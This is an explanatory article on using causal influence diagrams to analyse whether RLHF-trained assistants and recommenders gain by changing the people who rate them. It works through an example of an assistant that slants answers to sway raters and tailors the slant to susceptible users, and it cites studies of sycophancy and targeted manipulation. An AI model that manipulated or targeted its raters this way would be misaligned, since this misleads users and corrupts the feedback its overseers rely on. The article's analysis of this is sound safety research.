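# Causal influence diagram analysis of incentives to influence human feedback

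## The question and the diagrams used to answer it

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent the choices available to an agent, the outcomes that count towards its score, and other relevant factors, and its arrows represent causal influence. Decision analysts drew the first influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make good decisions. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have used a causal version to work out, from an AI system's design, which parts of the world the system could raise its score by changing, including the person whose judgments train it.

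A rater must read an answer before rating it, and reading it can change the rater's beliefs, mood or confidence. An AI system that learns from ratings can therefore get a higher rating either by giving a better answer or by giving one that leaves the rater more inclined to score it well. The rating is a single number, so nobody can tell from it alone which happened.

The pattern shows up in experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three, with 2,405 participants in all. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. People who talked to the endorsing version came away surer that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also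 rated its responses as higher in quality, and across the experiments this difference was roughly 9 to 15 percent. The comparison doesn't show whether the change in people's attitudes caused the higher ratings, since people may simply enjoy agreement and reward it without having changed their minds.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The data behind real assistants therefore does not necessarily teach flattery across the board. The pressure to flatter depends on the claim, the topic, the user and how the annotators worked.

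### How human feedback trains a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the part that trains the model on people's preferences.

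The feedback usually takes the form of a comparison. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give a small example. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model named Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred the second. To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the probability of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

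$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Two options with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that scores one point higher than the other has about a 73 percent chance. Training the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change any probability.

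In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, is trained to maximize its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty guards against the policy exploiting weaknesses in an imperfect reward model. But swayed raters would be a problem even if the reward model predicted every rating perfectly, because it would give high scores to answers that win raters over, just as the raters did.

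### A rater, two answers and three nodes

A small invented example keeps the arithmetic in view. An assistant can answer a question in one of two ways: plainly, or with a slant that tends to win the reader over. Call this choice D. After reading, the rater is either swayed (H = 1) or not (H = 0). A plain answer sways the rater with probability 0.1 and a slanted one with probability 0.7. The rater then gives a rating U, equal to 6 + 4H for a plain answer and 5 + 4H for a slanted one. The expected ratings are

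- plain: 6 + 4 × 0.1 = 6.4
- slanted: 5 + 4 × 0.7 = 7.8

An assistant that maximises its expected rating will slant its answer, even though a rater in either state of mind rates the plain answer one point higher. Slanting loses that point but adds 4 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 2.4 points by changing the rater's state of mind, for a net gain of 1.4 points.

The diagram of this situation has three nodes. D is a decision node, which the agent controls. H is a chance node, a feature of the world that the agent may affect but does not set. U is a utility node, the quantity the agent maximises. An arrow runs from D to H because the answer can sway the rater, and another runs from H to U because a swayed rater scores more generously. A third runs from D to U because the rater also responds to the answer itself. The agent's choice therefore affects the rating both directly, through the quality of the answer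 (D → U), and indirectly, by changing the rater (D → H → U).

The human state (H) and the feedback (U) need separate nodes because H is what the rater believes or feels, while U is the number or click that the system receives. Researchers can measure them separately. For example, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how people use assistants with varying degrees of sycophancy, records opinion change and confidence alongside users' perceptions of the assistant.

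*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) follows the convention of drawing decisions as squares and utilities as diamonds. It uses dotted arrows for information links, which run into a decision node from something the agent can observe before it chooses. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, give the example of a Mr Jones who reads the weather forecast before deciding whether to water his lawn. An information link runs from the forecast to his decision, and a causal arrow runs from his decision to the greenness of the grass. The assistant in the running example observes nothing that varies, so no arrow enters D. If it could read a profile of the rater, a dotted arrow would run from the profile to D, and one could ask whether the assistant would tailor its answer to that profile.

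Formally, a CID is a directed acyclic graph whose nodes fall into these three groups and whose utility nodes have no outgoing arrows. "Acyclic" means that no chain of arrows leads back to where it began. A CID can still represent a feedback loop if each moment has its own nodes, so that today's rating can affect tomorrow's answer but not today's. Often a single round is enough. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat each prompt as independent of the others, with one response and one reward. A diagram with one decision fits that case.

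A language model in use receives no ratings, so it is unclear what its utility node could stand for. Everitt and colleagues concede in their 2019 paper that the utility is "a kind of fiction" once training has ended and the policy is fixed. They argue that the system still acts as if it were maximising its training reward, so incentives read from the diagram still help to predict its behaviour. This assumes that training worked well, since a poorly trained assistant might never discover that slanting its answers earns higher ratings.

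### From the diagram to counterfactuals

The arrows show which variables can affect which others, but not by how much. Computing anything requires adding the quantities, which turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model (SCIM). *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines a SCIM as the diagram, a set of background variables for whatever the diagram omits, a function for each node other than the decision, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The functions are deterministic, so all the chance in the model comes from the background variables, which are independent of one another.

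The running example already gives the function for the rating, which is 6 + 4H or 5 + 4H. The function for H needs a background variable for the type of rater. The simplest choice has three types. One rater in ten is swayed by either answer, six in ten only by the slanted answer, and three in ten by neither. This split reproduces the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.7. Other splits, such as one that includes a few raters swayed only by the plain answer, would give the same probabilities and the same averages below.

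The decision node has no function until the agent chooses a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to a choice. Every node then has a function, and the SCIM becomes an ordinary structural causal model (SCM), which Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect. Three of his tools can be used here.

The first is the do-operator. Writing do(H = 0) means replacing the function for H with the constant 0, so that the rater is unswayed whichever answer they read, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This differs from selecting the raters who happened to stay unswayed. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin to choose between its two answers. Three-quarters of the raters who end up unswayed will have read the plain answer, because the slanted one sways most of its readers, and the average rating from this unswayed group is 5.75. Under do(H = 0), exactly half the raters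 have read each answer, and the average is 5.5. The 5.75 average mixes the effect of being unswayed with the effect of having more often read the plain answer.

A variable's potential response is the value it would take under a given intervention. For example, $H_{\text{slanted}}$ is the state a particular rater would be in after reading the slanted answer, regardless of which answer that rater actually reads. For the six in ten raters persuaded only by the slanted answer, $H_{\text{slanted}}$ is 1 and $H_{\text{plain}}$ is 0.

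A nested counterfactual puts one potential response inside another. An example is the rating that the plain answer would get from a rater in the state that the slanted answer would have produced, written $U_{\text{plain},\,H_{\text{slanted}}}$. To evaluate it, one works out how the slanted answer would have left the rater, fixes H at that value, and computes the rating of the plain answer. *Agent Incentives* has a similar case, in which a recommender system chooses posts, the posts shape a user's opinion, and both the posts and the opinion affect clicks. The nested quantity in that case is how readily the user would click on the default post while holding the opinions that some other post would have instilled.

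| Rater | Share | Plain answer | Slanted answer | Plain answer, rater as the slanted one would leave them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swayed by either answer | 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Swayed only by the slanted answer | 0.6 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Swayed by neither | 0.3 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Average rating | | 6.4 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

The assistant cannot get 8.8 because it gives only one answer, which acts both through H and in other ways. Everitt and colleagues suggest picturing this quantity by giving the agent two copies of its decision, one that acts on the world only through H and one that acts in every other way. If the first copy is "slanted" and the second is "plain", the model returns 8.8. Setting the copies separately shows how much the agent gains from its effect on the rater, apart from everything else the answer does. The formal notion of an incentive to control a variable is based on that comparison.

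This analysis depends on the arrows being causal, and correlations alone don't always reveal which causal arrows exist. Suppose the slanted answer swayed every rater and the plain answer swayed none, so that slanted answers always earned 9 and plain ones 6. A diagram with an arrow from H to U would fit those ratings perfectly, but so would one without it, in which raters simply like slanted answers better. Changing the rater raises the rating only in the diagram with the arrow. Everitt and colleagues give a similar pair of diagrams, which imply the same probabilities under every policy but different incentives for the agent.

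### Where the tools come from

Influence diagrams began as a way to avoid drawing very large decision trees. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used them in 1973, to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to put a value on information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. In their classic 1984 chapter, reprinted in a journal as *Influence Diagrams* (2005), Ronald Howard and James Matheson presented the diagram as a description that a computer can process and a layperson can follow. According to a historical note also titled *Influence diagrams* (2005), the original diagrams had only a mild influence because they lacked a formal basis for such things as reading off which variables are independent.

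Pearl's work on causal models supplied much of the missing theory. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with first combining it with game theory, in diagrams with several agents. The SCIM descends more directly from a 2002 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid, who called his informal version a functional influence diagram. Dawid (2014) later preferred to treat causation without potential responses or deterministic functions, an approach he considered philosophically and mathematically more straightforward. His objection to these elements has some force here, because a nested counterfactual depends on how a rater would have reacted to an answer they never read, and no observation of that rater can establish this.

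Most of the work applying these diagrams to AI came from researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The 2019 paper on safety frameworks drew a range of proposed training schemes as CIDs, including reward modelling from human feedback, so that readers could compare their assumptions. Decision analysts had used the diagrams to help someone choose, but *Agent Incentives* (2021), which merged two earlier preprints, used them to predict what a system trained on a given objective would do. It also proved which incentives a graph's structure allows. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considered the case in which a person's own preferences are at risk, and proposed training agents on an objective that does not reward changing them.

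## Finding where an agent gains by changing the human

The assistant in the running example gains 1.4 points by slanting its answer, entirely through its effect on the rater. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give general definitions for such comparisons and rules for applying them to a diagram when the numbers are unknown. Value of control, a concept they borrowed from decision analysis, is what an agent would gain if it could set a variable directly. They also introduced the instrumental control incentive (ICI), which concerns only the influence the agent already has through its decision.

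### Value of control

To find the value of control of a variable X, one lets the agent choose a new function for X along with its policy, and checks whether its best attainable expected utility goes up. The value of control is positive when the following difference is above zero:

$$\max_{g^X,\, \pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] - \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes, which in the example is just the rating, and $g^X$ is the new function. $g^X$ can combine the inputs X already had (its parents in the graph and its own background variable) in any way, but it can't use any others. The intervention do(X = x) is the special case where $g^X$ is constant.

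Without any such power, the assistant's best expected rating is 7.8. If it could choose the function for H, it would make every rater swayed regardless of which answer they read. A plain answer would then earn 10 and a slanted one 9, so the assistant would answer plainly, since it would no longer need the slant to sway raters. The value of control of H is therefore 10 − 7.8 = 2.2.

A variable can have positive value of control only if a directed path leads from it to a utility node. Some of these paths run through the agent's own decision. In the lawn example from the Causal Incentives Working Group, Mr Jones might value control over the weather forecast, because a more accurate forecast would help him decide when to water. He also sees whether the newspaper has arrived, but controlling this would gain him nothing, because it carries no information about how much water the grass needs. The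 exact rule therefore requires a directed path that remains after such useless information links are removed.

A variable can have positive value of control even if the agent can't influence it. Suppose half of all raters arrive in a good mood and add a point to whatever they read. Controlling that mood would raise the assistant's average score by half a point, but the mood comes before the answer, so nothing the assistant writes can change it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) raised this objection to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), which had treated positive value of control as an incentive. Under that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so. Carey and colleagues concluded that the older definition overstates the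 incentives that shape an agent's policy. *Agent Incentives* later kept both value of control and a concept limited to what the agent can influence, under separate names.

### The instrumental control incentive

A narrower definition has to count only the influence that the decision really has. The ICI does this with a nested counterfactual, in which X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually makes. Everitt and colleagues note in their piece for the Working Group that picking out the variables the agent can affect, and then imagining it had full control of them, would only measure value of control again.

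By the definition in *Agent Incentives*, X has an ICI in a decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ when every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D;\, \pi^*] \neq \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D;\, \pi^*]$$

The decision context is whatever the agent observes before choosing. The right-hand side is the utility it then expects, and the left-hand side is the utility it would expect if X alone responded as though the decision had been d. The formula does not specify which d to use. Carey and colleagues' earlier version did, requiring that for every optimal policy the two sides differ for some context that can actually occur and some alternative decision d. The condition cannot require a difference for every d, because the two sides always agree when d is the decision the agent was going to make anyway.

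The assistant observes nothing, and its only optimal policy is to slant its answer, so the right-hand side is 7.8. The left-hand side keeps the slanted answer but puts each rater in the state that a plain answer would have left them in. Only one in ten is then swayed, so the expected rating is 5 + 4 × 0.1 = 5.4. The two sides differ, so there is an ICI on H. There is no ICI on the rater's mood on arrival, because the assistant's answer does not affect it.

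The requirement that the inequality hold for all optimal policies can matter a lot. If the assistant had a third possible answer that every rater would score at exactly 7.8, swayed or not, that answer would tie with the slanted one for first place. The policy of giving it would be optimal but fail the inequality, so there would be no ICI on H. Yet an assistant that chose the slanted answer would still be swaying raters and gaining from it. If the third answer scored 7.7 instead, the slanted answer would be the only optimal one and the ICI would return. So when a particular model has no ICI on the human, some optimal policy does not depend on influencing them, but others may.

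### Pearl's natural indirect effect

The definition uses a comparison that Pearl had already named the natural indirect effect, the part of a cause's effect that travels through an intermediate variable. Pearl (2013) explained in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first presented in 2001, why this is harder to define than a direct effect. One can isolate a direct effect by holding the intermediate variables fixed and changing the cause, but no such procedure works for an indirect effect, because holding variables fixed never blocks the direct arrow.

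His solution was to hold the cause X at a reference value $x^*$ and change only the intermediate variable Z, giving it the value it would have taken under a different cause x:

$$\mathrm{NIE}(x, x^*; Y) = \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*,\, Z_x}) - \mathbb{E}(Y_{x^*})$$

Pearl gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. We can isolate the drug's effect through aspirin by imagining that we withhold the drug but give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken while on it. Any change in recovery must then come from the aspirin.

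In an ICI, the cause is the agent's decision and the reference value is the decision an optimal policy makes. The natural indirect effect of switching from the slanted answer to the plain one is 5.4 − 7.8 = −2.4. There is an ICI on a variable when, for every optimal policy, this kind of effect is nonzero for some alternative decision in some context.

The result depends on the reference value. If we start from the plain answer and switch to the slanted one, the indirect effect is 8.8 − 6.4 = 2.4. This is the same size as before only because swaying the rater adds four points to either answer. If it added four points to a slanted answer but just one to a plain answer, the effect would still be −2.4 measured from the slanted answer but only 0.6 measured from the plain one. Measuring what a well-behaved assistant would gain through the rater could therefore badly underestimate how much an optimised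 assistant depends on influencing the rater.

### The graphical criterion

All of these calculations require a full structural causal influence model, but the main theorem on ICIs needs only the diagram. A causal influence diagram with a single decision admits an ICI on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. "Admits" means that at least one model compatible with the diagram has the incentive. The rater diagram admits an ICI on H because it contains the path D → H → U.

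One half of the proof shows that without such a path there can be no incentive. If the path is missing, then either the decision cannot reach X or X cannot reach any utility node, since otherwise the two paths could be joined into one. If the decision cannot reach X, then X would have had the same value under any other decision, so the nested counterfactual replaces X with itself. If X cannot reach a utility node, replacing its value leaves every utility unchanged. In both cases, utility is the same for every setting of the background variables, so its expected value is the same too. The argument uses only the graph, so it holds for any functions, any probabilities and any policy, optimal or not.

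The other half shows that whenever the path exists, some model has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues build one in which the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal choice is 1. If the decision stays at 1 but X takes the value it would have had under a decision of 0, that 0 passes down the path and utility falls from 1 to 0. For the rater diagram, this model describes a rater whom slanted answers always sway and plain ones never do, and whose rating depends only on whether they have been swayed. Few real raters are like that, but the proof requires only that the graph permit one. So no rule based on the arrows alone could rule out the incentive for a variable on such a path.

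At the level of graphs, the ICI strictly refines value of control. Apart from the decision itself, any variable that admits an ICI also admits positive value of control, but the converse does not hold. In a particular model, though, a variable can have either one without the other. The copying model has an ICI on X but no positive value of control, because the decision already sets X to the value that maximizes the agent's utility.

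### Diagnosing a content recommender

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to show posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want it to use polarising posts to make the user click more predictably. The diagram has a node for the user's original opinions and another for the system's model of those opinions, which the system can consult when choosing posts. As before, the posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's later opinions.

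Every node other than the decision leads to clicks, so all of them admit positive value of control. The system would benefit, for instance, if users had arrived with opinions that led to more clicks. But only two nodes lie on a path from posts to clicks: the clicks themselves and the influenced opinions. The designers intended the ICI on clicks, which leads the system to offer posts that people want to open. The ICI on influenced opinions is the problem. Everitt and colleagues suggest that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender could raise the click rate with posts that stir strong emotions. The diagnosis also indicates where to intervene, and they propose a redesign in which opinions no longer affect the score.

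The criterion can be applied only to nodes included in the diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, begin with a diagram of a recommender that contains only its recommendations, its record of the user's behaviour and its rewards. It has no node for the user's interests, so no path runs through them. They then imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends appear in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Users' interests therefore affect their clicks in ways the record doesn't capture, and recommendations may change those interests. Once Kasirzadeh and Evans add a node for these hidden interests, paths from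 recommendation to reward run through it. They regard paths that pass only through the record as safe and intended, and paths through the interests as the source of what they call user tampering.

### Admitting an incentive and having one

The same graph, with the path D → H → U, can describe raters who react very differently. The table below varies only the number of points that a swayed rater adds to the rating in the running example. The fifth column gives the expected rating of the best answer if each rater were in the state that the other answer would have produced.

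| Points added if swayed | Plain | Slanted | Best answer | Best answer, rater as the other would leave them | ICI on H | Value of control of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 | 7.8 | slanted | 5.4 | yes | 2.2 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 5.7 | plain | 6.7 | yes | 0.9 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | plain | 6.0 | no | 0 |
| −4 | 5.6 | 2.2 | plain | 3.2 | yes | 0.4 |

If swaying the raters adds nothing to the agent's utility, the model has no instrumental control incentive (ICI) on H, even though the graph admits one. Anyone who knew this would remove the arrow from H to U. Usually nobody knows, and the arrow stays because the effect is possible.

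An ICI on the human doesn't imply that the agent will manipulate anyone. When swayed raters add one point, there is an ICI on H even though the assistant does best by answering plainly. The assistant would gain 0.6 points if it could combine the plain answer with the slanted answer's effect on the rater, but it can't, and slanting would lose it a full point.

Raters in the last row mark the assistant down when they have been swayed, perhaps because they resent it. The ICI exists here because swaying them would lower the assistant's rating, so the assistant does best by leaving them alone. The nested counterfactual lowers the rating by 2.4 points, the same as in the first row, where the best policy is to sway as many raters as possible. The definition requires only that the two sides be unequal, so an ICI doesn't show whether the assistant gains by swaying raters or by leaving them alone.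 The graph also doesn't show how strong an ICI is, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

The related concept of intention does capture direction. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines it roughly as follows: an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good had it guaranteed the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were sure of the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. A guarantee that the car would be destroyed anyway would not change his mind, so he did not intend to destroy it.

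The same test separates the first two rows of the table. In the first row, the assistant slants its answer and earns 7.8. If raters were guaranteed to end up as the slanted answer would leave them, the plain answer would earn 8.8, so the assistant slants in order to sway them. In the second row, the assistant answers plainly and earns 6.1. If raters were guaranteed to end up as the plain answer would leave them, the slanted answer would earn only 5.1, so the rater's state is not the assistant's reason for answering plainly. Both rows have an ICI on H, but the assistant intends to change the rater only in the first. Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the ICI, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the graph alone.

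In another of their examples, a recommender earns a point if the user watches, and it can get the user to watch by either matching their taste or showing addictive content. Both policies are optimal and the ICI on watching is present under both, so the incentive doesn't determine which method the recommender uses. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), which describes causal influence diagrams as a common toolkit for analysing incentives, accordingly treats incentives as one of four aspects of manipulation, alongside intent, covertness and harm.

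### Looser readings of the diagram

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal, but never that it has one, because a variable need not depend on another that points to it. By an instrumental goal they mean an event that the agent can cause and that would increase its reward, so the term, unlike the ICI, specifies the direction of the change. Accounts of the method often drop the distinction between admitting an incentive and having one. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), for example, says that, given a causal graph, the analysis "tells us what the agent is incentivized to do", which is a stronger claim than the graph alone supports.

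Kasirzadeh and Evans use "ICI" loosely, treating one as present on every node along a path from decision to utility. In the terms of *Agent Incentives*, such a path shows only that the graph admits an ICI. They use "instrumental goal" more strictly, reserving it for influence that raises expected reward and regarding the path as a precondition. Even the founding papers are inconsistent. In the text of *Agent Incentives*, the user's influenced opinions have an ICI, while the caption to the same diagram uses the more careful "admits". Farquhar and colleagues restate the theorem correctly but then caption a bare diagram as one in which the agent has the incentive.

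A path through the user's opinions gives a designer good reason to test whether changed opinions alter clicks, and by how much, but it is not evidence that they do. If the diagram is right, a missing path rules out an ICI on those opinions without any measurement. Even a confirmed ICI describes only optimal policies, and whether a trained system acts on it has to be tested by experiment. The ICI also leaves out side effects, in which an agent changes people without gaining anything by it.

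The theorem that a missing path rules out an ICI covers only diagrams with one decision and one agent. Longer interactions can sometimes be modelled this way, either by holding all the other decisions to fixed policies or by treating the agent's whole policy as a single decision. This can fail when a system has several learning components. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic system, in which the actor chooses actions, the critic scores them, and the actor's utility is the critic's score. The state of the world does not lie on a path from the action to that score, so under the criterion, the actor has no ICI on it. Yet the critic learns to predict the reward that actions lead to, and the actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state. A reward model trained on human ratings can play the critic's part, scoring an answer from its text alone after learning from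 raters whom earlier answers had swayed.

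## Finding which human traits an agent will tailor its behaviour to

The assistant in the running example gives every rater the same answer because it has no information about them. Suppose it can read a profile showing whether a rater is susceptible to slanted answers, and that 75 percent of raters have this trait, V. A slanted answer sways 90 percent of susceptible raters and 10 percent of the rest, while a plain answer sways 10 percent of either group. Across all raters, the probability of being swayed is still 0.7 for a slanted answer and 0.1 for a plain one. The diagram gains a node V, an arrow V → H because the trait affects whether the rater is swayed, and an information link V → D.

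| Rater | Share | Plain answer | Slanted answer | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | 0.75 | 6.4 | 8.6 | slanted |
| Not susceptible | 0.25 | 6.4 | 5.4 | plain |

The optimal policy gives slanted answers to susceptible raters and plain answers to everyone else. Its average rating is 0.75 × 8.6 + 0.25 × 6.4 = 8.05.

### What the trait is worth to the agent

Without the profile, the assistant's best average was 7.8, so seeing V is worth 0.25 points. Decision analysts call this the value of information of V. For any variable X, it is the best expected utility the agent can attain when it sees X before deciding, minus the best it can attain when it doesn't:

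$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \text{ with } X \to D \;\; - \;\; \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}] \text{ without } X \to D$$

In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) gives the example of a player who earns one point for correctly guessing how a fair coin landed. Seeing the coin first raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the coin's value of information is 0.5. Value of information is defined only for variables that the decision doesn't affect, since an agent can't see the results of its choice before choosing.

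The extra 0.25 points come from the quarter of raters whom the slant doesn't help to sway. With the profile, the agent gives them a plain answer, which they rate one point higher. The agent sways 70 percent of raters with or without the profile.

The profile does more harm when susceptible raters are rare. Suppose they make up only 2 percent of raters. An assistant that can't see V then does best by answering everyone plainly, while one that can see it slants its answers for the 2 percent and raises its average by 0.02 × 2.2 = 0.044 points. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) found that language models trained on simulated feedback learned to target vulnerable users even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable.

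A real assistant is more likely to see a cue, such as the rater's writing style, than a label. Suppose 75 percent of raters are susceptible and the cue correctly identifies 90 percent of each group. A rater who looks resistant then has a 25 percent chance of being susceptible. Slanting is the better choice only when that chance is above about 31 percent, so the assistant answers these raters plainly and averages 7.86 points, 0.06 more than it would without the cue. If the cue were right only 80 percent of the time, a rater who looked resistant would have a 43 percent chance of being susceptible. The assistant would then slant for everyone, so the cue would not raise its average, even though it would still help to predict ratings.

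### Reading useful information from the graph

When the numbers are unknown, a test called d-separation shows which variables could be informative. It determines whether learning about one variable could reveal anything about another when the values of the variables in some set Z are already known. Information, unlike causal influence, can travel against the arrows, so the test considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point.

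A set of variables Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) with B in Z, or a collider (A → B ← C) with neither B nor any of its descendants in Z.

Colliders are the least intuitive case. Suppose that instead of V, the assistant sees a rater's average past rating, which depends on both the rater's susceptibility and the website where they gave those ratings. The website has no effect on how they will react now, so knowing it alone would not help the assistant. Knowing it alongside the average helps the assistant tell whether a high average reflects a susceptible rater or a site where everyone scores generously. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) restates d-separation in terms of changes and repairs: one changes something upstream of the first variable, repairs any known value this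 has disturbed by changing that value's other causes, and checks whether the second variable could have changed. Here, changing the website shifts the average, and restoring the average may require a different susceptibility, which can change the next rating.

An observation X is nonrequisite if the decision and the other observations d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision:

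$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

An observation is requisite if the assistant's decision D and its other observations leave open a path from that observation to U. V is requisite because none of them blocks the path V → H → U. Suppose the profile also shows an account number that affects only what the assistant sees. Knowing D blocks the path from the number through D to U. The other path, number → D ← V → H → U, is open at the collider D, but knowing V blocks it. The number is therefore nonrequisite.

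Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits positive value of information for X if and only if X is requisite once the link X → D is in place. Earlier researchers had shown that a nonrequisite observation has no value. The converse is harder to prove, because a variable can predict utility without changing the best decision, as the 80 percent cue does. Everitt and colleagues say that an attempted proof from 1999 missed this step, and they construct a model in which the observation must have value. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter, 2013) presents an algorithm that finds the requisite information in time proportional to the size of the graph.

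Deleting every information link from a nonrequisite observation gives the minimal reduction of the diagram. The agent can still achieve the same expected utility, because some optimal policy ignores all those observations at once. The agent can get such a policy by following any optimal policy but treating every rater as if they had the same account number, chosen from those that can occur.

### The response incentive

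Value of information measures what an agent would gain by knowing something. A response incentive concerns which changes in the world would change its decision. A policy responds to X if, for some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the background variables,

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to an intervention on X. Everitt, Fox and colleagues stress in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that the intervention comes after the agent has chosen its policy, so the agent can't revise the policy to account for it. In the running example, the only optimal policy gives a susceptible rater the slanted answer. Intervening on V to make that rater resistant would switch the answer to the plain one, so there is a response incentive on V.

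The agent can respond to a variable without observing it directly. If tiredness makes raters more susceptible, a change in tiredness can change V, and therefore the answer, even if the assistant never observes how tired the raters are. Carey and colleagues, who introduced the concept, describe it as picking out changes that a decision has "both ability and interest in responding to".

Under the graphical criterion, a diagram with one decision admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision. A directed path lets the agent respond to X, and if the path remains in the minimal reduction, the agent may have an interest in doing so.

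One direction of the proof uses an optimal policy that ignores nonrequisite observations. If no path from X to D remains after the reduction, changing X can't affect anything this policy uses. This optimal policy therefore doesn't respond to X, so there is no response incentive.

For the other direction, Everitt and colleagues build a model in which the agent has to respond to a variable X. In the simplest version, a hidden coin S is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the agent chooses D, and its utility is S × D. The agent observes W = X × S. X is normally 1, so W equals S and the agent earns 1 every time by copying W. If X is set to 0, W is always 0 and the agent can match the coin only by chance, so its decision must sometimes differ from the one it would otherwise have made. When the path that makes W useful contains colliders, the model has several coins and extra observations that show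 only whether neighbouring coins agree. The agent has to multiply all its observations to recover the coin it needs.

A variable has a response incentive only if every optimal policy responds to it, so the definition can miss a dependence. Suppose the assistant sees two identical copies of the profile. An optimal policy can read either one, so neither copy has a response incentive on its own, and removing just one would not lower the assistant's expected utility. Every optimal policy still responds to V, which determines both copies. Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, and under that version the two copies together have a response incentive.

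### How the two concepts differ

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, high school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. High school is therefore a requisite observation and gender is not.

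Race has no value of information here, because it adds nothing once the predictor knows the high school. Yet the diagram admits a response incentive on race, since a change of race could change the high school and so the prediction. If the university hides the high school from the predictor, the diagram admits positive value of information for race, but there can be no response incentive because no path leads from race to the prediction. Whether an agent would benefit from observing a trait therefore doesn't determine whether its behaviour responds to that trait.

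The response incentive is the one relevant to counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision would stay the same if a sensitive attribute were changed. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies violate this condition if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute.

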